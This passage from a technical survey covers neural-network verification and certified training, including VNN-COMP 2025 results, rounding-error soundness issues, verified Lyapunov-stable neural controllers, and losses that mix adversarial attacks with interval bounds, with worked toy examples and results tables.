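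All the cases share the network's weight matrices and differ only in their slopes and multipliers, so a GPU can bound thousands of them in one batch. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the verifier also optimises the bounds on the hidden units and adds cutting planes, extra linear constraints that exclude impossible points of the relaxation. For smaller networks, it can pass its tight values of l and u to a MILP solver.

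### What verifiers can decide in 100 seconds

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which verifiers run on cloud computers of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit, and the limits for one benchmark may not add up to more than six hours. Seven tools completed the 2025 round. (Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, announced the next round for July 2026 in Lisbon.)

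| Benchmark | Parameters | Input dimensions | Time limit per instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s |
| Residual network, Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s |

Katz and colleagues had tested Reluplex on the same collision-avoidance networks. Those runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The largest network in the competition, an ImageNet classifier, has 138 million parameters, but some of the properties checked on it allow changes to only a single pixel.

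α,β-CROWN won. In the main track it settled 2,575 instances, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. The runner-up, NeuralSAT, entered the same 16 benchmarks and settled 2,437, so it failed on at least 138 instances that another tool could decide. Under one of the two scoring rules α,β-CROWN reached the maximum of 1,600 points, but this doesn't mean that it solved everything. A tool scores 100 on a benchmark when no other tool does better, however many instances remain open.

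The counts are also weak evidence about ordinary test images, because benchmark proposers select the instances. For CIFAR-100, they removed every image that plain CROWN could certify. They had also trained these networks using CROWN's bounds, which is probably much of the reason a verifier can handle their millions of parameters.

Another benchmark shows how little size has to do with difficulty. Relusplitter takes a network and rewrites it so that it computes the same function with more unstable units. One way to do this is to replace a unit that is always on, with input and output t, by two units:

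t = c + max(0, t − c) − max(0, c − t).

If c lies inside the range of t, both new units are unstable. The network is exactly as robust as before but harder to verify. A timeout can therefore result from how a network computes its answer rather than from a lack of robustness.

A complete verifier must run under a time limit. If α,β-CROWN reaches that limit, it returns "unknown", as an incomplete verifier does, and the competition awards no points for either. Faster hardware helps only a little. A verifier that had to examine every on-off pattern at a million cases per second could cover 26 unstable units in 100 seconds, and a machine a thousand times faster would add only ten more. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks of Xiao and colleagues had several hundred unstable units per image at 8/255. Good bounds eliminate most patterns, but nobody can tell in advance whether they will eliminate enough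 for the verifier to finish in time. A certified accuracy measured with a complete verifier is therefore still a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, and it depends on the time limit and the machine.

### Proofs and rounding errors

The definition of soundness assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. At ε = 1.74999999, the toy network's worst margin is 0.00000002, so the network is robust. In 32-bit arithmetic, ε rounds to 1.75, which makes the margin zero.

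In 2025, such errors affected the competition's results for the first time. The organisers re-ran the reported counterexamples on their own machine and found that some violated the property on one kind of hardware but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues published two sets of results, one requiring a strict violation and one allowing a tolerance of 0.000001. The tolerance makes more counterexamples valid, and any proof claimed for the same instance is then judged wrong. This affected 51 proofs from four tools (NeuralSAT, CORA, NNV and PyRAT). Some of those proofs may still be mathematically correct, since the counterexamples only come within a millionth of a violation. α,β-CROWN had no incorrect results under either rule, but it also computes its bounds in 32-bit or 64-bit floating point.

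The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and gives 10 for a right one, but judges can detect a wrong proof only if someone finds a counterexample. Two benchmarks address this. SoundnessBench contains hidden counterexamples that PGD has trouble finding, so a verifier that claims a proof on one of these instances probably has a bug. The other encodes 100 random 3-SAT formulas, whose correct answers are known in advance, as networks, much as Katz and colleagues did in their NP-completeness proof. In the longer term, the organisers want verifiers to output proofs that an independent program can check.

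### An exact solver in the training loop

Exact solvers were too slow for training image classifiers, but robot controllers are more manageable. Training a controller involves covering one region of states instead of thousands of images, and a network with a few dozen units can be enough.

The state of a pendulum, for example, consists of its angle and its speed of rotation. At each time step, the controller takes the state x and outputs an action u, such as a motor torque, and the laws of motion determine the next state x′. The aim is to prove that the system always settles at a goal state x*, such as the upright position. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which it settles there.

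A Lyapunov function V proves this without following whole trajectories. Like a measure of energy, V is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. If V falls by a fixed proportion at every step, the state must approach the goal. This condition involves only one step at a time, so a verifier can check it the same way it checks robustness, by searching a box of states for the worst violation.

Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, trained a controller and a Lyapunov function together, with a MILP solver inside the loop. They used neural networks for both, and a further network to approximate the laws of motion. Their Lyapunov function is

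V(x) = φ(x) − φ(x*) + ‖R(x − x*)‖₁,

where φ is a network and R is a matrix that training can adjust. This is zero at the goal by construction. The solver then finds two maxima over the box:

- the largest value of a‖R(x − x*)‖₁ − V(x), which is positive if V is too small somewhere;
- the largest value of V(x′) − (1 − c)V(x), which is positive if V fails to fall fast enough somewhere.

Here a and c are small positive constants. All the networks use leaky ReLUs, which pass on a fraction of a negative input, so each unit needs one on-off variable, as in the verification of classifiers. If both maxima are zero, the conditions hold in the whole box. The system might still leave the box, so the box need not be a region of attraction. A third program therefore finds the lowest value ρ of V on the box's boundary. Dai and colleagues took the states inside the box with V below ρ as the region of attraction,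 but this left a gap that some of them closed in 2024.

A one-dimensional system shows how training can use the solver's answer. Let the next state be x′ = 1.5x + u, so that the state moves away from zero without control. The controller is u = −wx, with an action limit of 1. Let V(x) = |x|, and require V to fall by at least 10% per step for x between −1 and 1. With w = 0.4, the next state is 1.1x, and the largest violation is 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2, at x = 1 and x = −1.

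One option is to add the counterexample x = 1 to a training set. Ordinary gradient descent then adjusts the weights until no stored state violates the condition, which happens here when w reaches 0.6. The solver then searches again. Dai and colleagues also store the other counterexamples the solver finds during its search.

The alternative is to differentiate the maximum itself with respect to the weights. After the solver finishes, Dai and colleagues fix the on-off variables at their optimal values and keep only the constraints that hold with equality. This leaves a system of linear equations, As = b, and the maximum is q · A⁻¹b + d. The entries of A, b, q and d depend on the weights through explicit formulas, so standard software can compute the gradient. In the example, the maximum is 0.6 − w and its slope is −1, so a training step increases w. The gradient is undefined where a tiny change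 in the weights would alter the optimal on-off pattern, a problem similar to tied maxima in adversarial training.

Dai and colleagues compared the two options on a pendulum and on quadrotors (drones with four rotors). The 2D quadrotor moves only in a vertical plane. The table gives average times until the solver found no more violations.

| System | State dimensions | Hidden units (motion, controller, Lyapunov) | Stored counterexamples | Gradient of the maximum |
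|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 10, 4, 16 | 8.4 s | 224 s |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 14, 10, 24 | 948 s | 1,005 s |
| 3D quadrotor | 12 | 20, 24, 36 | not finished after 5 days | 65.7 h |

Storing counterexamples works well in two dimensions, where a few states represent the whole box. In twelve dimensions, Dai and colleagues suspect that training overfits to the stored states and causes new violations elsewhere. They call the comparison inconclusive. It covers only three runs on the 3D quadrotor, and the 2D average for stored counterexamples leaves out two runs that timed out after six hours. The boxes were also small, and on a larger one, runs on the 2D quadrotor took a day with either option.

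In 10,000 simulations of the 2D quadrotor from random starting states, the neural controller reached the goal 9,996 times, compared with 8,078 for a standard linear controller. The simulations used the real equations of motion, but the proof applies to the network that approximates them. For the 3D quadrotor the approximation was fairly rough, because a more accurate network would have been too large for the solver. In simulations with the real equations, the Lyapunov function sometimes rose, although the drone still reached its goal. Training stopped when the maxima were around 0.000001 instead of zero, to allow for the solver's rounding.

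### Back to inexpensive attacks

Three years later, several of the same researchers removed the solver from the training loop. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) use PGD to find large batches of counterexamples on a GPU, and run α,β-CROWN only after training. Missing a counterexample during training matters less than missing one in a robustness test, because the final verification will expose it.

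Avoiding MILP also lets the proof apply to the equations of motion themselves rather than to an approximation. A MILP needs piecewise linear functions, whereas α,β-CROWN can bound sines and cosines directly. Because the state has so few dimensions, the verifier cuts the box of states into smaller boxes and bounds each one, instead of splitting units.

Yang and colleagues also changed the condition. Dai and colleagues had required V to fall everywhere in the box, which may be impossible. In the one-coordinate example, suppose the action limit is 0.5 instead of 1. At x = 1, even the strongest action gives x′ = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the state does not move and no controller can satisfy the condition. Yang and colleagues require V to fall only at states where it is below ρ, and require those states to remain in the box. With ρ = 0.8 and w = 0.6, the controller meets both requirements. The earlier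 method did not guarantee that states stay in the region it had found, because the system moves in discrete steps and a state could jump out of the box to an unchecked point where V is also below ρ. The second requirement prevents this. On the 2D quadrotor, PGD kept finding violations of the old condition throughout training, so verification would have failed. Training succeeded with the new condition.

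This allowed them to handle output feedback, in which the controller receives only sensor readings and another network, the observer, estimates the state. The estimation errors add state dimensions, so the 2D quadrotor has eight in this setting. But training on single states did little to make the networks easy to verify, even with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights. Training took about eight minutes for each version of the 2D quadrotor, while verification took 1.1 hours with full state feedback and 8.9 hours with output feedback.

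### CT-BaB: splitting boxes during training

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, brought the verifier's computation back into training, but as a linear bound that needs no solver. (Zhouxing Shi had also led the 2021 work on shorter interval training.) For every state, they define a violation that is positive only if the state lies in the proposed region and V falls too slowly or the next state leaves the box. Their method, CT-BaB, then works as follows:

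1. Cut the box of states into a grid of smaller boxes, roughly as many as fit in one training batch.
2. For each small box, compute a linear upper bound on the violation, using intervals for the hidden units as in CROWN-IBP.
3. Update the controller, the Lyapunov function and any observer to reduce the positive bounds. The loss also contains a PGD term with a very small weight.
4. After each pass, halve every box whose bound is still positive. Try each dimension and choose the one that gives the two halves the lowest total loss.
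5. When training has converged, pass the boxes to α,β-CROWN, which keeps splitting those that remain unproven.

Another loss term penalises a proposed region that contains too few randomly sampled states. Without it, training could satisfy the condition by shrinking the region to almost nothing, much as a classifier can become robust by giving every input the same label.

The splitting rule also works on the toy network at ε = 1.5, if the weights stay fixed and a negative bound on the margin counts as a violation. The linear bound for the whole box is −1. Halving the box along x₁ gives bounds of +1.5 and −0.5, a total violation of 0.5. Halving it along x₂ gives a bound of −0.5 for each half, a total violation of 1, so the rule selects x₁. It also selects x₁ at the next two splits.

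| Range of x₁ | Linear bound on the margin | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 to 1.5 | −1 | Split |
| −1.5 to 0 | +1.5 | Proven |
| 0 to 1.5 | −0.5 | Split |
| 0 to 0.75 | +0.8 | Proven |
| 0.75 to 1.5 | −0.1 | Split |
| 0.75 to 1.125 | +0.58 | Proven |
| 1.125 to 1.5 | +0.17 | Proven |

Three splits are enough to prove robustness without changing the weights, whereas training on the undivided box would have kept shrinking them. Splitting reduces over-regularisation because it tightens the bound without the network having to adapt. It may also weaken the paradox of certified training, since fewer units are unstable in a small box.

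The table compares the two methods on the 2D quadrotor. The volume is that of the proven region of attraction.

| Setting | Method | Training | Verification | Total | Volume of region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full state | PGD counterexamples | 8.1 min | 1.1 h | 1.24 h | 3.29 |
| Full state | CT-BaB | 1.5 h | 49 s | 1.51 h | 54.39 |
| Output feedback | PGD counterexamples | 7.5 min | 8.9 h | 9.02 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
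| Output feedback | CT-BaB | 2.0 h | 0.8 h | 2.8 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

With output feedback, verification is 11 times faster and the region's volume is 164 times larger. With the full state, verification is about 80 times faster and the volume is 16 times larger, but the total time increases because training takes much longer. These volume ratios correspond to much smaller increases in width. In eight dimensions, a region 1.9 times as wide in every direction has about 164 times the volume, and in six dimensions, a region 1.6 times as wide has about 16 times the volume.

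The short verification times also depend on starting the verifier from the boxes produced during training. When α,β-CROWN started from the undivided box, it took 144 seconds for the full-state quadrotor and had not finished the output-feedback quadrotor after 12 hours. For the output-feedback quadrotor, the number of boxes had grown during training from 44,032 to about 20 million, and 94% of them needed no further splitting. For the rest, the verifier examined 2.7 billion cases, at nearly a million per second. It can work this fast only because the networks are tiny, with eight units in each hidden layer.

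### Why images are different

Halving each side of an eight-dimensional box gives 256 smaller boxes. Doing the same for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input coordinates, gives 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵. Splitting only a few coordinates doesn't help much. If a unit in the first layer gives all 3,072 coordinates equal weight, halving the range of one of them narrows the unit's interval by less than 0.02%. In the toy network, a single split of x₁ narrows both units' intervals by a quarter.

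A controller also has one box of states, and the splits made in one pass through it remain useful in the next. An image classifier needs separate splits for every training image. At 20 million boxes per image, CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would require storing and bounding a trillion boxes.

Verifiers for image classifiers therefore split units instead of inputs. PyRAT, which came third in the 2025 competition, splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks. Shi and colleagues suggest splitting ReLUs during training to reach higher-dimensional systems, but they have not tested it. One difficulty is that a case such as "first unit on" covers different inputs after every training step, whereas a small box always contains the same states. A split that tightened the bound at one step may therefore not help at a later one. Multi-layer image classifiers also have many more units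 than these controllers, and each image has its own unstable units.

### A convex program for one hidden layer

A solver normally cannot handle both levels of adversarial training at once, but it can for a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and a single output. In 2020, Pilanci and Ergen showed that ordinary training of such a network can be rewritten as a convex problem, which has no poor local optima. Bai, Gautam, Sojoudi and co-authors extended this to adversarial training in 2021.

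The method starts from the on-off pattern of a hidden unit across the training set. If the pattern is fixed, the unit's output for training input xₖ is either v · xₖ, where v holds its weights, or zero. Both are linear in v. The unit's outgoing weight can be absorbed into v, apart from its sign. The program therefore includes a vector v for every possible pattern and each sign, and requires v to produce its pattern:

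v · xₖ ≥ 0 where the unit is on, and v · xₖ ≤ 0 where it is off.

The score is now linear in the unknowns, so a convex loss gives a convex problem. To make the network robust, Bai and colleagues tighten the constraints so that no perturbation of size ε can switch a unit:

v · xₖ ≥ ε‖v‖₁ where the unit is on, and v · xₖ ≤ −ε‖v‖₁ where it is off.

Every hidden unit is then stable in the box around each training input, so the network is linear there. The worst perturbation lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, so the inner maximum has a convex closed form. A solver can find the best network that satisfies these constraints. The network's worst-case training loss is exact, so no stronger attack on the training inputs can raise it, but this guarantee does not extend to new inputs.

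The constraints exclude many robust networks, including the toy network. At its original input (0, 0), both hidden units receive zero, so no nonzero weights satisfy the constraints for any positive ε, although the network is robust up to 1.75. The convex program's optimum is therefore only an upper bound on the lowest worst-case loss that an unrestricted network of this kind could reach.

The number of on-off patterns also limits the method. For units without an added constant, a hundred training points allow at most 200 patterns in two dimensions and almost four trillion in ten, and even a small image has hundreds of dimensions. Bai and colleagues therefore sample patterns at random, which keeps the program manageable, but its solution may no longer be the global optimum.

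## Losses that mix attacks with bounds, from 2022

At ε = 1, interval bounds put the toy network's lowest margin at −0.5, but the true value is 1.5. Training on these bounds would therefore keep shrinking the hidden weights, even though a verifier such as α,β-CROWN can prove the same network robust using one linear bound and no splitting.

Once such verifiers existed, the training loss no longer had to be a sound bound. The verifier supplies the proof after training, so a loss that underestimates the worst case may leave a network unproven or even non-robust, but it cannot produce a false certificate. The aim is to train a network that is accurate, robust and verifiable within the verifier's time limit. COLT took this approach in 2020 but trained the network in stages. From 2022 on, researchers combined attacks and interval bounds in a single loss for the whole network.

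### IBP-R: a wider attack and a smaller relaxation

IBP-R, the method of *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, modifies ordinary adversarial training by running the attack over a larger box than the verifier will check and by adding a penalty to the loss on the area of the relaxations the verifier will use. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) gives the attack radius as 4.2/255 for a test radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

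The triangle around an unstable ReLU has area −l · u/2, which is 2 for each unit in the toy network at ε = 1. The stability penalty of Xiao and colleagues depends on the same product l · u, but it hardly changes while a unit is very unstable. By contrast, shrinking a unit's weights by 1% reduces the area by about 2%, however large the weights are.

The wider attack also increases the loss. If the toy network has to be robust at ε = 1 but is attacked at ε = 2.1, the same ratio as on CIFAR-10, the attack lowers the margin to −0.7 instead of 1.5.

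On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP-R reached a certified accuracy of 61.97%, slightly above COLT's 60.5%. At 8/255 it reached only 27.87%, below the 34.97% that plain interval training had already achieved. Its penalty on the hidden units was apparently too weak to make networks verifiable against perturbations this large.

### SABR: intervals on a small box

Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, kept the interval loss but applied it to a small part of the input box. Their method, SABR (small adversarial bounding regions), has four steps:

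1. Run PGD in the full box to find a point with high loss.
2. Place a smaller box of radius λε around this point, where λ is a fixed ratio between 0 and 1.
3. If the small box extends beyond the full one, shift it inwards until it fits.
4. Compute interval bounds for the small box and train on the resulting pessimistic scores.

Suppose PGD ends at the corner (1, 1) of the toy network's box and λ is 0.5. The small box then covers x₁ and x₂ from 0 to 1. The first unit's input lies between 0 and 2 and the second's between −1 and 1, so the interval bound on the margin is 3.5 − 2 − 1 = 0.5. For any λ, the bound is 1.5 − 2λ. At λ = 0 this equals the margin at the point PGD found, and at λ = 1 it equals the interval bound for the full box.

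The toy network's bound improves in proportion as the box shrinks, but in trained networks the improvement can be faster. Consider a ReLU whose input interval is centred at −1. With a radius of 1, the unit is always off, so its output has width zero. With a radius of 2, the output ranges from 0 to 1, and with a radius of 4, from 0 to 3. Müller and colleagues found that interval centres in trained networks are more often negative than positive, and proved that the average output width of a ReLU then grows faster than in proportion to the input radius. Most linear layers in their networks multiplied the width by between 10 and 100, so a small reduction at the input can make a large difference at the output.

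They also counted how many ReLUs were on or unstable in CIFAR-10 networks trained for ε = 2/255. SABR used λ = 0.05 here.

| Training | On, for single inputs | Unstable in the full box |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 26.2% | 1.18% |
| SABR | 35.9% | 3.67% |
| PGD | 36.5% | 65.5% |

The SABR network uses almost as many units as the PGD network, but interval bounds leave only about one-eighteenth as many unstable. This is close to what a verifier that splits ReLUs needs.

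The loss is not a sound bound, because the worst input may lie outside the small box. In the toy network, an attack that starts at (−0.8, 0) is in the dead triangle and stays there. With λ = 0.1, both units are off throughout the small box, so the margin is 3.5 and the gradient is zero, as in plain PGD training. With λ = 0.5, the small box is centred at (−0.5, 0) and reaches into the region where the units are on. The bound of 2.5 is still too high, but the gradient shrinks the weights that lower the margin.

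### TAPS: dividing the network

In 2023, Mao and colleagues introduced TAPS, which divides the network instead of the input box. It uses interval bounds to propagate the full box through the first part of the network, which gives a range for each hidden value at the dividing point. It then runs an attack that searches these ranges for values that produce a high loss in the second part. The intervals overestimate the range of values the first part can produce, while the attack may miss the worst case in the second part, so the two errors partly offset each other.

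TAPS trains both parts of the network together, unlike COLT, so the gradient must pass from the point the attack finds to the ends of the ranges, which depend on the first part's weights.

If we divide the toy network after its hidden units at ε = 1, each unit ranges from 0 to 2. The attack sets both to 2, which gives the same margin as intervals alone, −0.5. TAPS can do better than intervals only when more of the nonlinear computation comes after the dividing point. A variant, STAPS, starts from SABR's small box instead of the full one.

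### Expressive losses

De Palma and colleagues proposed that these methods succeed because they can adjust the balance between attack and bound, and that the exact way of combining the two matters much less. They call a family of losses expressive if a single parameter α, between 0 and 1, controls it as follows:

- at α = 0, the loss equals the loss at the attack's point;
- at α = 1, it equals the loss computed from a sound bound;
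- in between, it stays between these two values, and it rises continuously as α grows.

SABR meets this definition with λ as its α, because each small box lies inside every larger one. De Palma and colleagues then constructed three simpler examples. Let z_adv be the margin at the attack's point, z_int the interval bound on the margin, and L the training loss. For two classes, the three losses are:

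CC-IBP: L( (1 − α) · z_adv + α · z_int )

MTL-IBP: (1 − α) · L(z_adv) + α · L(z_int)

Exp-IBP: L(z_adv)^(1−α) · L(z_int)^α

CC stands for "convex combination" (here, a weighted average) and MTL for "multi-task learning". CC-IBP averages the margins, MTL-IBP averages the losses, and Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the losses. With more than two classes, CC-IBP averages each margin separately before computing the loss.

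In the toy network at ε = 1, z_adv is 1.5 if the attack succeeds, and z_int is −0.5. With L(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)) and α = 0.5, the values are:

| Loss | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only (α = 0) | log(1 + e^(−1.5)) | 0.201 |
| Exp-IBP | √(0.201 · 0.974) | 0.443 |
| CC-IBP | log(1 + e^(−0.5)) | 0.474 |
| SABR, box of half the width | log(1 + e^(−0.5)) | 0.474 |
| MTL-IBP | (0.201 + 0.974)/2 | 0.588 |
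| Intervals only (α = 1) | log(1 + e^(0.5)) | 0.974 |

SABR and CC-IBP agree here only because the toy network's interval bound changes linearly with the size of the box.

MTL-IBP is never below CC-IBP at the same α, because the training loss is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph lies on or above the graph. MTL-IBP is the value on the line between the attack's loss and the interval loss, while CC-IBP is the value on the graph at the same position, which here is the average margin of 0.5. Exp-IBP is never above MTL-IBP, because it is a geometric mean of the two losses and MTL-IBP is their arithmetic mean.

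The difference is large when a network resists the attack easily but has a poor bound. With z_adv = 10, z_int = −2 and α = 0.5, CC-IBP gives a loss of 0.018 and MTL-IBP gives 1.06. CC-IBP therefore does little to tighten the bound for a rival class whose score the attack cannot bring close to that of the correct class, while MTL-IBP continues to tighten it. MTL-IBP needs a smaller α than the other two to have a similar effect.

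None of the three losses is a sound bound when α is below 1. If the attack gets stuck in the toy network's dead triangle, z_adv is 3.5, and Exp-IBP at α = 0.5 gives a loss of 0.170, which is below the true worst-case loss of 0.201. The interval term still covers the full box, so the gradient continues to shrink the hidden weights. Training with these losses therefore cannot get stuck there, as it can with SABR when the box is very small.

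### Results on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet

The table gives clean and certified accuracy as the papers first reported them. Müller and colleagues certified the SABR networks with MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier. De Palma and colleagues first tried interval bounds and CROWN, then ran branch and bound with β-CROWN's bounds for up to 1,800 seconds per image.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255: clean | Certified | CIFAR-10, 8/255: clean | Certified | TinyImageNet, 1/255: clean | Certified |
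|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, short schedule | 66.84% | 52.85% | 48.94% | 34.97% | 25.92% | 17.87% |
| IBP-R | 78.19% | 61.97% | 51.43% | 27.87% | – | – |
| SABR | 79.24% | 62.84% | 52.38% | 35.13% | 28.85% | 20.46% |
| STAPS | 79.76% | 62.98% | 52.82% | 34.65% | 28.98% | 22.16% |
| CC-IBP | 80.09% | 63.78% | 53.71% | 35.27% | 38.61% | 26.39% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11% | 63.24% | 53.35% | 35.44% | 37.56% | 26.09% |
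| Exp-IBP | 80.61% | 61.65% | 53.97% | 35.04% | 38.71% | 26.18% |

At 2/255, mixed losses raise clean and certified accuracy by about ten points or more over plain interval training. At 8/255, they raise clean accuracy by three to five points but barely change certified accuracy. When De Palma and colleagues trained CC-IBP four times at this radius, its certified accuracy ranged from 34.73% to 35.34%, so differences of a few tenths between methods are within the variation between runs. SortNet, an architecture that limits how far its outputs can move, did better than all of these methods at 8/255, with 54.84% clean and 40.39% certified accuracy.

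De Palma and colleagues tuned their settings on the evaluation images, which they describe as common practice. This probably inflates all the results somewhat. In a separate CIFAR-10 study at 2/255, they chose α on held-out training images and limited branch and bound to 600 seconds. CC-IBP still reached 63.70% certified and 79.95% clean accuracy, so α at least does not seem overfitted in that setting.

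The large gain on TinyImageNet came mostly from tuning. SABR reached 25.85% certified and 38.68% clean accuracy after De Palma and colleagues reduced λ from 0.4 to 0.01 and increased the penalty on absolute weights fiftyfold. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels and ε = 1/255, Exp-IBP certified 13.30% of images, whereas Gowal and colleagues had certified 6.13% in 2018.

These results support the claim that the exact form of the loss matters little, but they do not establish that expressivity is the reason for the gains. *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* had already tested the MTL-IBP formula with α fixed at 0.5, inside a layer-by-layer procedure like COLT's. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, intervals certified 26.22% of images for that network and 34.64% for one trained with MTL-IBP at the same α. De Palma and colleagues attribute the difference to the layer-by-layer procedure and to their own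 use of Shi and colleagues' initialisation and penalties.

Networks also train faster with the simpler losses. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-IBP took about five hours on one graphics card, while Mao and colleagues reported about 39 hours for STAPS on different hardware.

### How much bound to include

Only a strong verifier can certify the networks trained for small radii, even though their training loss contains interval bounds. The table shows the certified accuracy of the CC-IBP networks under three verifiers.

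| Data and ε | α | Intervals | Better of intervals and CROWN | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.01 | 0.00% | 52.37% | 63.78% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.5 | 34.02% | 34.02% | 35.27% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.01 | 0.05% | 23.58% | 26.39% |

At a perturbation radius of 2/255, interval bounds cannot certify any images. With α at 0.01, the interval term is strong enough for branch and bound to verify the network, but too weak to make the interval bounds tight. At 8/255, branch and bound adds little, so training has to tighten the interval bounds, which requires a much larger α.

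As α grows, clean accuracy falls steadily, while certified accuracy under a strong verifier first rises and then falls. A larger α makes it possible to prove robustness for more of the robust images, but it also restricts the weights, so the network classifies fewer images correctly. In the held-out study at 2/255, CC-IBP certified 61.12% of test images with α = 0.003 and 63.70% with α = 0.01. Plain interval training, which corresponds to α = 1, certified 52.85% with the same architecture.

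Müller and colleagues saw the same pattern with SABR when they varied λ from 0.0125 to 1. At λ = 1, all their verifiers certified about the same share of images. As λ decreased, the share that intervals could certify dropped quickly, while the share that MN-BaB could certify rose at first and fell only when λ became very small. The best α therefore depends on the verifier and its time limit as well as on the radius. A stronger verifier can work with a smaller α, which preserves more clean accuracy.

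The attack is also necessary at small radii. When De Palma and colleagues replaced the adversarial example with the unperturbed image at a radius of 2/255, CC-IBP's certified accuracy fell from 63.78% to 38.80%, even though they raised α to compensate. At 8/255, it fell only from 35.27% to 33.21%. The strength of the attack mattered much less. At 2/255, a single-step attack from a random start gave 62.94%, compared with 63.78% for eight-step PGD, and reduced training time by almost 40%.

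### Does a closer estimate of the worst case help?

Müller and colleagues attribute SABR's success to how accurately it estimates the worst-case loss. They argue that the small box usually captures the worst-case loss of the full box while avoiding most of the error that intervals add. If they are right, the best α should be the one that brings the training loss closest to the true worst-case loss.

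De Palma and colleagues tested this on held-out CIFAR-10 images. They could not compute the worst-case loss exactly, so they ran branch and bound for 15 seconds on each margin and used the resulting upper bound. At 2/255, CC-IBP came closest to this bound with α = 0.003, but α = 0.01 gave the better network, with 2.6 points more certified accuracy and two points less clean accuracy. The training loss at α = 0.01 was above the upper bound, so it overestimated the worst-case loss.

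At 8/255, the better choice of α underestimated the branch-and-bound loss. This result is less conclusive because 15 seconds of branch and bound may leave a loose bound at that radius, so a loss below that bound could still be close to the true value.

SABR also fits the estimation account poorly. In the tests at 2/255, De Palma and colleagues ran its attack over a box of radius 4.2/255, so the small box could lie entirely outside the region that the verifier later checked. SABR still reached 63.33% certified accuracy, slightly more than Müller and colleagues had reported. A good training loss evidently has to produce a network that the verifier can handle, which can require constraining the weights more than the worst-case loss alone would.

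### Bounds that improve robustness to attacks

Mixed losses can also serve adversarial training's older aim of resisting attacks without proving robustness. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) examined when interval bounds help with this. They focused on training with single-step attacks, which is fast but prone to catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to stronger attacks.

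Interval bounds could plausibly prevent this, because they cover the whole box and do not depend on the attack's gradient. In the toy network, the interval term shrinks the hidden weights even when FGSM starts from (0, 0), where the gradient is zero.

De Palma and colleagues first trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs with plain FGSM. At a perturbation radius of 8/255, its accuracy under seven-step PGD collapsed about halfway through training, and at 24/255 it was zero by the third epoch. Adding either MTL-IBP or Exp-IBP prevented the collapse at both radii.

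MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP behave differently in such a deep network because interval widths multiply from layer to layer. In one run, the interval loss was above 10¹⁷ in the first epoch and 2.67 in the second. Suppose the attack's loss is 1 and the interval loss is 10¹⁷. MTL-IBP with α = 10⁻⁸ then gives a loss of about a billion, while Exp-IBP with α = 0.1 gives about 50. Once the interval loss has fallen to 10, it adds only 10⁻⁷ to MTL-IBP, which is practically no effect, but it still affects Exp-IBP. When De Palma and colleagues tuned both losses for the tightest intervals at 8/255, Exp-IBP reached an interval-certified accuracy of almost 20%, while MTL-IBP's was negligible.

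They also proposed a cheaper penalty, ForwAbs, which needs one extra forward pass instead of the two for interval bounds. It starts with the width of the input box, multiplies it by the absolute weights of each layer in turn, and ignores the ReLUs:

δ₁ = 2ε|W₁|1 and δₖ = |Wₖ|δₖ₋₁,

where 1 is a vector of ones. The training loss is the attack's loss plus λ times the sum of the final widths (λ is now the weight of the penalty). For the toy network at ε = 1, each hidden unit has a width of 4, so the rival's score has a width of 8. Interval bounds give 4 and the true width is 2. The estimate is very loose, but it shrinks with the same weights as the interval bound.

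De Palma and colleagues ran a harder comparison using N-FGSM, a single-step attack that avoids catastrophic overfitting at moderate radii by adding strong random noise before the step. They trained a seven-layer convolutional network for 160 epochs, increasing the radius over the first 80. Exp-IBP and ForwAbs used N-FGSM for their attack term. The table shows mean accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

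| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76% | 7.13% | 0.23% | 0.02% |
| N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 37.92% | 17.61% | 14.39% | 4.31% |
| Exp-IBP | 38.44% | 20.72% | 14.79% | 3.25% |
| Intervals only | 29.43% | 21.72% | 16.73% | 3.78% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 37.32% | 18.19% | 11.47% | 5.52% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 40.14% | 21.13% | 15.14% | 6.15% |

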